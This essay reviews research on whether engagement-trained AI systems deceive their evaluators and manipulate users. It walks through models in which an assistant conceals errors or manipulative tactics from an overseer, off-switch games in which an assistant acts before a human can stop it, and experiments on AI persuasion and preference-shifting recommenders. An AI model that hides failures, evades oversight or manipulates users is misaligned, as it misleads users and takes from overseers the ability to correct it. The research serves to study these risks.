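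The theorem describes the best policy according to the feedback, which real training doesn't reach. It doesn't measure the size of either failure, so both could be trivial. It also assumes that people form a belief about every possible sequence of events. The authors acknowledge that nobody does this in a complicated setting, and that people are more likely to judge a few features that matter to them. They expect real evaluators to do at least as badly as the ones in the model, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

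An evaluator can overestimate a policy even when no better one is available. Lang and colleagues constructed a case in which training picks the truly best action even though that action looks better than it is.

The model also fits some engagement signals better than others, because it requires the user to judge the reply. A thumbs-up is at least roughly such a judgment, but a user may stay for 14 minutes without judging anything.

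### An evaluator who knows the policy

The problem disappears in the special case where the person reading the log knows that this assistant always attempts the second installation and always suppresses errors. A successful installation leaves a message, so a log without one must mean that the installation failed. The person therefore correctly estimates the return at −9, and the assistant gains nothing by hiding the error.

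Lang and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and updates their beliefs perfectly, then J_obs equals J for every policy. They may still misjudge a single case, but their overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. Such an evaluator could even calculate the policy's expected return without observing anything.

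The paper calls this assumption unrealistic. A chatbot's policy is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can read its habits from them. The policy also changes during training, while the evaluator is still learning about the previous version. Still, the result shows that knowing what a system tends to do can make up for a poor view of individual cases. Training methods that explicitly model the evaluator's limited view draw on a similar idea.

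In an engagement product, even perfect knowledge of the policy does not change what training rewards. The overseer may know that the chatbot plays on loneliness and that the extra minutes are bad for people, but the counter still records 14 minutes, and training still uses the counter until someone changes the reward.

### How much error a bad policy needs

The gap between appearance and reality can be written as a single quantity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, define a policy's evaluation error as

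Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

They use it to restate the theorem as an inequality, before turning to a game in which a monitor searches for deception.

The derivation takes three lines. Let π* be a truly best policy and π′ the policy that looks best. Since π′ looks best,

J_obs(π′) ≥ J_obs(π*)

Each observed return is the true return plus the evaluation error, so

J(π′) + Δ(π′) ≥ J(π*) + Δ(π*)

Moving the errors to one side and the true returns to the other gives

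Δ(π′) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π′)

A worse policy can look best only if its extra evaluation error is at least as large as the true return it gives up. This is little more than arithmetic. It doesn't depend on how the evaluator forms beliefs or on whether observations are deterministic, so it applies to minutes as well as to ratings.

In the chatbot example, manipulation loses 10 − 4 = 6 points of true return compared with honesty. Honesty has no evaluation error, and manipulation with concealment has an error of 11 − 4 = 7. Because this error is at least as large as the loss, manipulation with concealment can look best. It does here, with an apparent return of 11 compared with 10 for honesty.

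The inequality also shows how the overseer reduces the error in the minute count. Without oversight, the count overstates the value of manipulation by 14 − 4 = 10. The overseer's penalties subtract 20q on average, which leaves an error of 10 − 20q. At q = 0.3 the error is 4, which is less than the loss of 6, so manipulation cannot win. At q = 0.2 the error is 6 and the two options tie. Concealment lowers the minute count by 1, but it also reduces the average penalty from 6 to 2, so the error rises from 4 to 7, which is more than the loss.

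An error that affects every policy equally does no harm. If the counter added five minutes to every conversation, the ranking would stay the same. The harm comes from differences in error between policies. If an overseer could show that no policy's error exceeds another's by more than 1, they would know that choosing the policy that looks best would leave users at most 1 point worse off than the policy that is best for them. But calculating the error requires an estimate of the true return, which engagement data don't supply.

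### Why an assistant with good aims might hide something

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that an assistant can hide information from its overseer without having bad aims. In their model, an assistant and a human receive exactly the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward depends on. The human is both user and overseer. An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that would have given the human strictly more information.

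The paper gives three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere with what a person sees. One is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. For example, someone asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones will work with the other software on the machine. If it has no other way to communicate, its best action is to hide the incompatible versions so that the person picks one that works. A ranked feed also withholds most of its material, and few users would prefer an unfiltered list.

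This kind of interference can inform a person who knows the assistant's policy. A shortened list on its own contains less information than a full one, but a person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns from the short list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues proved that if one considers whole policies instead of single actions, there is always an optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the human that involves no interference, though it may require the human to follow an elaborate convention.

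An assistant may also misreport information to learn what the person wants. In the paper's example, someone chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors, but both available machines are built for ordinary ones. The assistant falsely reports that one is a graphics machine, sees which one the person picks, and uses this knowledge when it later chooses for them. Many people would object to this, though it serves the person's preferences within the model. The assistant doesn't need to do it if the person can simply say what they like.

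The remaining reason is that people make mistakes, and more information can lead to more of them. Suppose that one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A reader of a long manual learns which setting is better and by how much. A reader of a short summary learns only which is better, so they value that setting at the average, 4. In the model, people choose wrongly more often when the options seem close in value. In one version, a reader of the manual picks the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. A reader of the summary picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual, even though it knows nothing that the person couldn't know.

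One experiment simulated a human choosing among five products. The human could see one feature of each product, and the assistant could see another feature of some of them. When the assistant knew nothing extra, every product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more hiding products helped, up to the point where it hid too much of what the human knew. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide every product but one, in effect making the choice itself. Because the people were simulated too, the experiment measures how strong the incentives are in the model, not how often they arise in practice.

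Before concluding that a system's aims are bad, an overseer who catches it withholding information therefore needs to ask whether it could easily have told the person instead, and what it left out. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant that can communicate freely doesn't need to hide things to pass on what it knows. They add that some shortening is still reasonable, because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Hiding an incompatible program helps the person who made the request, but none of the paper's examples gives an assistant a good reason to hide from its overseer a tactic that the overseer would penalise.

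### Bypassing the overseer for a shared goal

A similar complication arises when an assistant acts without waiting for approval. The original off-switch game is a 2017 model of whether an AI lets a human shut it down. In this model, an assistant that is unsure what a rational human wants does best to leave the decision to them. This result depends on the human knowing everything the assistant knows.

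*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, removed that assumption. In its example, an assistant has written code to delete some files, designed for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it wrote, and only the human knows which system the computer runs. The four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Old code gains 3 points on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New code loses 5 on the old system and gains 5 on the new one.

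If the assistant always asks first, the human does best by approving the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares the human's goal sometimes has reason to act before the human can stop it.

Giving the human more information doesn't always restore deference. In a variant of the game, Garber and colleagues let the human see the operating system's full version number instead of only its first digit. The average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant's best policy was now to ask less often. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, but deference need not increase steadily as the human learns more.

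The human's expectations can also make asking useless. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a hazard its operator can't see. The robot doesn't ask for a check, because the operator thinks the job is probably safe and would tell it to carry on.

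## Do people have weaknesses that nobody has listed?

Experiments on people can partly test the assumption that some forms of influence would escape even a well-informed overseer.

A system could apply a known technique better than people do, for example by producing twenty supporting facts in the time a canvasser needs for two. It could tailor a known technique to one person, for example by praising them for the thing they are insecure about. Or it could use a technique that nobody has described. An overseer who knows the research on persuasion could recognise the rapid supply of facts, and might recognise the tailored praise if they also knew the person. Only an undescribed technique would escape an overseer who had read all the research. An overseer who doesn't know the research can miss all three, so better use of known techniques already matters in practice.

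### Known techniques applied better

The largest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that models persuade mostly by supplying a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model tried to persuade participants of a position, and they rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations averaged nine minutes and raised agreement by about 9 points compared with a group who had no such conversation. A month later, about 40% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

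The researchers randomly varied the instructions given to the models. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, while others specified a strategy from persuasion research, such as storytelling. Telling models to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction.

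The study included a small search for persuasive replies. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. The team did not specify which techniques to favour. With open-source models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Part of what the search found was therefore an old technique, giving more facts.

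The extra claims probably don't account for the whole gain. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, leaving almost 2 points unexplained. This estimate is rough because the strategies differed in more than the number of claims. The reward model may have selected more relevant facts or clearer sentences. It may also have found something nobody has described, but counting claims can't show whether it did.

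Persuading someone with true and relevant facts isn't manipulation in itself, because the facts inform their judgement. But in the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Overseers can look for false claims with existing tools, as the team's automated fact-checker agreed closely with professional fact-checkers.

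Google DeepMind tested techniques that most people would call manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. For some of them, the model was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear. For others, it also had a hidden goal, but was told not to deceive anyone and was not told to use such cues. A control group read one-sided flip cards instead. The researchers measured whether people's beliefs changed and whether they would act on them, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

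In the policy conversations, an automated judge looked for eight listed cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the people who talked to the model under these two conditions did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. Both groups did so more often than the people who read the cards.

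The instructions to manipulate made some difference in the other subjects. In finance, they led more people to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but not to reverse one. In health, they led more people to reverse their preference. Without them, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief in the policy conversations, though the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

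The judge in this study could count only the cues on its list, so the study mainly covers known techniques. In the policy conversations, the model was about as persuasive without instructions to manipulate, even though it used cues in fewer than a third as many replies, so most of the persuasion probably came from something else. That was most likely ordinary argument, but the study can't rule out kinds of influence missing from the list. People in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a weakness may be unlisted simply because nobody has studied the people who have it. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health as areas still to test, and these matter most for a chatbot rewarded for the time lonely people spend with it.

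In a smaller trial, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people invented decisions, either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as handling a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. A neutral agent tried to help them. Two other agents had the hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and only one of these also had a list of tactics from psychology.

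| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and listed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifts to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
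| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives different values for two of the financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way. The percentages may not apply to real users, because the decisions were hypothetical and the team had screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable.

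Adding the listed tactics did not increase harmful shifts, but it made people more suspicious in the financial decisions. An optimiser rewarded for influence and penalised for being noticed would therefore have gained little from using them.

Sabour and colleagues also classified each reply from the agent that had the list according to the tactic it used. In the emotional decisions, 2.9% of these replies fitted none of the named tactics. Most of those used familiar techniques, reassuring people and reinforcing what they already believed. This was the closest the study came to looking for undescribed techniques.

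Users can miss even familiar techniques. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied dark patterns, a web-design term for features that mislead or pressure people into doing things they otherwise might not. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply. Participants readily spotted false claims of authority, sexualised role-play and intrusive questions, but often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task. Some noticed a manipulative reply and liked it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining.

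All eleven patterns came from published research and reported incidents, so this study also concerns known techniques. It suggests which ones users will complain about, and an overseer who relies on complaints will probably hear about sexualised role-play well before flattery. Shi and colleagues cite similar results from web design, where Luguri and Strahilevitz found that subtle tricks more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

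### Known techniques fitted to one person

Personal information made little difference in the British experiment, though many people fear that AI will work out each person's weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using such information. The simplest gave the model a participant's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it. The others also used nine facts such as age and party affiliation to train the model or to choose its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

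However, the personal information in this comparison was collected from strangers minutes earlier, whereas a companion chatbot may have months of somebody's confidences to draw on. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of tailoring during a conversation, because the models without personal information could still read and respond to what people wrote. In the same experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of that advantage may come from answering the doubts a person raises.

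Other results are less clear. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others that found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, and suggest that studies may conflict because they tailor messages in different ways. In Sabour's trial, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the financial decisions. This hints that a system could target low self-esteem, but the trial did not test one that did.

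Influence fitted to one person is hard for an overseer to spot, even if its effect is modest. A reviewer who reads "You were right to trust your instincts" in a sample of replies can't tell whether it is a pleasantry or praise for the one decision the user's family is worried about.

### Searches that start without a list

A better way to look for undescribed techniques is to have a machine search for ways to steer people, without naming any techniques in advance. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three simple games. Training a network directly against people would have been too slow, so the researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate how people played. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the imitation, and tested the adversary on new people.

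In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would give a reward. It had to allot exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but its goal was to make players prefer one of them. The 157 players chose that square 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary achieved this by rewarding its preferred square early on, until players had settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards in rounds when players were unlikely to choose that square, so players seldom saw those rewards.

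In another game, players had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individual player, but it still raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In the last game, players gave money to a partner, the amount tripled, and the partner chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first and then sharply cut its repayments. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between the two sides' earnings.

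These searches could have found techniques nobody had described, since they weren't given a list of known ones. Most of what they found looks familiar. Confidence tricksters win trust with early payments, and psychologists have long known that occasional rewards can keep a habit going. Timing rewards so that they stay hidden is less familiar, though some swindlers might recognise it. Dezfouli and colleagues left the relation between the adversary's tactics and known biases to future research.

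In the game with the squares, the adversary adapted to each player by tracking their earlier choices. When players tended to alternate between squares, it timed the unwanted rewards to match that pattern. The tactics were also specific to people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the imitation of human players to choose its square only 58% of the time. The researchers could work out what the adversary was doing because the games were simple. A feed or chatbot has many more ways to act on people, so its tactics would be much harder to work out from a few simulated rounds.

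The best candidate for an undescribed manipulation technique comes from computer vision. An image classifier can mistake an elephant for a clock after changes to the picture that a person would see as faint noise or not notice at all. A search finds these changes by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the classifier more confident of the wrong answer. People had generally assumed that humans were immune. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

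In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and could look for as long as they liked. For example, the search might have pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat or, at other times, more like a truck. With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, they chose the version pushed towards the category in the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3% of the time. Larger changes had a greater effect on people, and two related experiments with different comparisons also found a bias.

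No advertiser could have listed these patterns of pixels, and an overseer who looked at the pictures would see nothing to object to. But the effect was very small, and it appeared when people had to answer a question that many would find meaningless. They could still correctly say what the photographs showed. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that similar changes could make a face seem more trustworthy, but they did not test this. A small effect can still be useful to an optimiser, since ByteDance's A/B test detected a 0.04% change in active days. The researchers in this study did not measure whether the altered images affect how long people look or whether they come back.

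How often people agree with machines can also depend heavily on how experimenters ask the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* revisited an earlier experiment in which people had often guessed what a classifier would call a strange picture. One picture showed a fluorescent orange curve that the classifier labelled a volcano. When the other answers also shared the picture's obvious features, as a lighter and a table lamp share those of the orange curve, people agreed with the classifier only about as often as chance would predict. Those pictures were plainly odd, so this result doesn't refute the experiments with faint changes, but it is a reason to want evidence from tasks closer to ordinary life than choosing from a fixed set of answers.

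### Doubts about brainwashing and addiction

Some reports about chatbots describe far stronger effects. When users campaigned for the return of GPT-4o, for example, some people spoke of brainwashing. Sceptics answer that brainwashing, meaning an outside force that can make anyone believe anything, was never real. The idea spread in the 1950s because of alarm about American prisoners held by communists, and people later applied it to cults. The sceptics point out that prisoners tended to return to their old views once home, and that cults kept only a few per cent of the people they attracted.

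On this view, people join a cult because it offers something they lack, and someone absorbed in a chatbot is like a person who gives up everything for a new love. The attachment may be disastrous, but it comes mostly from the person's own needs. Critics reply that schools, ceremonies and neighbours give whole societies the same beliefs, so conditioning plainly works in some form. Part of the disagreement is about how much the word "brainwashing" should cover.

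The sceptics are persuasive in doubting that there are techniques that would overpower anyone. Their arguments apply much less to small effects, which are mostly what an engagement optimiser produces. Their account is also compatible with manipulation, because a system can exploit loneliness it did not create. It suggests that an overseer should look at which users are affected as well as what the chatbot writes.

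Researchers also disagree about dependence on chatbots. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review found that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In psychology, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when separated from them, so fondness or frequent use is not enough. Addiction also requires more than heavy use, such as a loss of control or persistence despite real harm.

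The review found that the evidence is weak, which doesn't show that nobody becomes attached or addicted. The reviewers did not aim to cover every study, and they had to reconstruct their selection because the original search records had not survived. They describe a wide range of involvement with these systems. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate support from the chatbot.

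Other work reports more serious trouble. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research in which some people's use followed addictive patterns and disrupted their daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design may be partly to blame. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, covers studies of users who grieved when a company altered or removed their companion chatbot. Suffering on separation is a sign of attachment, so these studies support part of the stronger claim. The support is limited because one of the studies is based on interviews with 25 people, and none of this work shows how common such grief is.

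The dispute is only indirectly relevant to undescribed techniques, because a person could become dependent on a chatbot that used only constant availability and praise, while a new technique could make millions of people stay one minute longer without making any of them dependent.

### What would count as a discovery

To show that a machine had found a previously unknown technique, researchers would need to list the known techniques before the search began. Otherwise someone could file almost any result under a broad heading such as "exploits attention" and call it familiar. The researchers would then have to show that the new technique works on people who played no part in the search. They would need to randomly assign these people to receive messages with or without the technique, and the messages would have to match in everything on the list, including the number of facts and the amount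 of praise.

Specialists would also have to fail to recognise the weakness. Researchers could show pairs of messages to psychologists, advertisers and fraud investigators and ask which message in each pair had the greater effect. If the specialists did no better than chance, an overseer with the same knowledge would probably miss the weakness too. Veerabadran and colleagues applied a similar standard when they criticised earlier image experiments, where the changes were so visible that an observer could guess how other people would answer.

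A technique can surprise specialists without being manipulative, since a machine might discover an unusually clear way to explain a difficult subject. To tell the difference, researchers could describe the technique to the people it influenced and ask whether they were content to be influenced that way. Most would presumably be happy with a clearer explanation. Another team should also be able to use the description to reproduce the effect with new material, which would rule out the possibility that the first messages worked by luck.

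None of these experiments meets the whole standard. The altered images come closest, but they have not changed any choice that matters to people. Dezfouli's adversary did change people's choices, but no specialist was asked to predict its tactics beforehand. The easiest next step may be to study the almost 2 points of unexplained persuasion in the British experiment. Someone could repeat the selection of replies, pair each selected reply with a rejected one that makes just as many claims, and try both on new participants. If specialists can pick the more persuasive reply, the search has probably become better at using a technique they already know. If they can't, and people object once they learn how the reply persuaded them, that would be good evidence of an undescribed technique.

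## Does training for engagement find such weaknesses?

Recommender systems were being optimised to hold people's attention long before chatbots were. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and social networks built their products around them in the 2010s. If training for engagement tends to find weaknesses in people, we are most likely to see it in these systems.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that this had already happened. He claimed that an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to change users so that they become more predictable, rather than just learning what each user likes, because it can then pick items they are likely to click. He thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, so the algorithm would push people towards extremes. He listed a resurgence of fascism among the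 consequences.

This is two claims. The first is that feeds change people. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that training favours such feeds because the people they change click more.

### Objections to Russell's claim

Extreme content may simply get clicks immediately. In an online discussion called *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one commenter proposed separating the explanations by asking whether training would still select an algorithm that recommends extreme videos if they did not make anyone's views more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because such videos get clicks in the short term anyway. If so, the videos might still change some viewers, but that would not be why the algorithm recommends them.

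Many deployed systems also count only near-term responses. A score built from predicted likes and replies, such as X's, does not include what somebody will click next month. Facebook and other companies, however, have begun to use reinforcement learning, which can count later rewards too.

Feeds also haven't made people very predictable so far. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company would still value a small improvement on 1%, but it is hard to find one among so much noise.

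Narayanan himself objects that users and creators also shape the result. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. The company wanted people to see more from friends and family, but divisive posts gained reach. Publishers can exploit such a formula on their own. A former social media producer said that Fox News deliberately posted divisive material to draw comments. Several studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites. A feed can therefore become more extreme even if the algorithm has not learned how to change people.

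### How far ahead the learner looks

Whether changing users increases the total reward depends on the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards. Suppose a feed shows one item per session. Item A averages 0.5 clicks in each of two sessions. Item B averages only 0.4 clicks in the first session, but it changes the user, so it averages 0.8 in the second.

| Item | First session | Second session | Total |
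|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A learner that counts one session picks A, and a learner that counts both picks B. Many learners lie in between, because they multiply later rewards by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. For these, B wins when

0.4 + 0.8g > 0.5 + 0.5g

which simplifies to g > 1/3. If the change lasts for ever and each further session counts g times as much as the one before, the threshold falls to 1/4.

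A short horizon protects users only from influence that reduces clicks at first. If B got 0.6 clicks in the first session, both learners would pick it, and the user would change just the same. This is a numerical example of the commenter's objection. The one-session learner would change the user despite having no incentive to.

A one-session learner can also take advantage of changes that it had no reason to cause. Feeds often show people something unfamiliar to find out whether they like it. If this feed showed B at random in 5% of sessions, 64% of users would have seen it at least once after 20 sessions (1 − 0.95^20). Once users have seen B, it gets 0.8 clicks from them and A gets 0.5, so a learner that detects the difference will keep showing them B.

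A longer horizon can also protect users. A clickbait item might get 0.6 clicks now but annoy people so much that it gets only 0.3 later. The one-session learner chooses it over A, but the two-session learner rejects it because its total is only 0.9. Facebook's year-long test of notifications revealed a similar problem. A longer horizon discourages a company from wearing out its users, but it also makes it worthwhile to put effort into changing them.

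### Tests that look further than the learner

A company can favour B even if its learner looks only one session ahead. Suppose it compares two versions of the feed, and one happens to show B first because of a setting that boosts new topics. After one session, the version with A leads 0.5 clicks to 0.4. After two, the version with B leads 0.6 to 0.5 per session, so the company ships that version.

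How much this matters depends on how soon the influence raises engagement. A seven-day test of the kind Meta's chat team runs covers several sessions for a regular user, so it can favour a change that raises engagement within days. Long tests are rare, so companies would seldom select for influence that takes months to do so.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this mechanism in simulations. They point out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by changing its users, or the mix of people who use it, so that clicks become easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" when a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the performance measure stays the same.

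Their simplest demonstration with reinforcement learning is a game that a learner plays against its own past self. In each round, the learner can defect or cooperate. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains one point in the next round. Cooperating is like showing B. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and the learners did so when trained on their own. The researchers then added an outer loop, which plays the same role as a series of A/B tests. It trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With the outer loop, learners in large populations often cooperated.

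Some of the learners cooperated even when the outer loop judged them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner inclined to cooperate has probably just done so, and is therefore collecting the reward when it is judged. A company could make a similar mistake if it compared versions of a feed on users who had already spent months with them. Even without an outer loop, a common algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore all future rewards.

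The team also simulated a news site, where seeing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and both the readership and its interests changed faster. The readership typically ended up as a single type of user. The researchers had built the possibility of these shifts into the simulation, so the result is evidence of how strongly training exploits them but not of how common they are. The outer loop increased the shifts only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly and reduced them among less accurate ones, so a weak recommender may give little warning of what a better one would do.

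### Simulated feeds that change simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) formalised the commenter's test in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This excludes extreme content that the system would have recommended anyway.

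They then simulated a feed that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking their own side's articles, up to 75%.

Q-learning, this time counting future clicks, found a three-stage strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked them. For the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For centrists, whom it could not polarise, it mostly recommended what they already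 liked.

A rough calculation shows why the middle stage can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles take the strong left user to the 75% limit. Each gets 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing article would, a loss of 2.4 in total. If the last 15 recommendations are left-wing articles, each gains 0.35 clicks, or 5.25 in total.

However, a crude strategy earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this concerning because training kept settling on the polarising strategy when a safer one earned almost as much reward. It also means that a company could have given up the polarising strategy with little loss of reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans had assumed the polarising effect, citing research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan, and they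 described their version of it as greatly simplified.

The simulation closest to Russell's claim comes from a paper he co-wrote, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The paper represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a system could gain more engagement by shifting their tastes there. The researchers trained one system to look a single step ahead and another to maximise engagement over the long term. They scored each user's choices by the user's tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

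| Value of the items users chose | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system |
|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system scored clearly higher on engagement but gave users nothing of value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system moved users towards the same spot, but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it. Initial tastes are an imperfect standard, because people often change their minds for good reasons.

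The paper's main purpose was to estimate such shifts before a company launches a new system. Carroll and colleagues trained a network on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how their tastes would change under a different recommender. In the simulation, the method ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the worst one, putting its value by users' initial tastes at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. Such estimates can also serve as a penalty in training. The method has to assume a rule for how people choose, given their tastes. The researchers had designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote that the extent of such influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

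All three studies therefore show that ordinary training methods will find and use a way to change people if one exists and is rewarded soon enough. They can't show that real users have such weaknesses, because the researchers designed the simulated users.

### Feeds that serve what people do not endorse

Field studies have mostly examined an easier question, whether feeds show people things they say they don't want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, the top ten from the platform's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like them.

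The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in a plain list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents and left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents. Participants wanted tweets like the ranked ones slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. On this evidence, the ranking served people badly on politics and about as well as a plain list on everything else.

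What people say they want isn't always good for them or for anyone else. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted, the new lists were less angry and partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less abuse of the reader's own side. Abuse of the other side stayed at about the same level.

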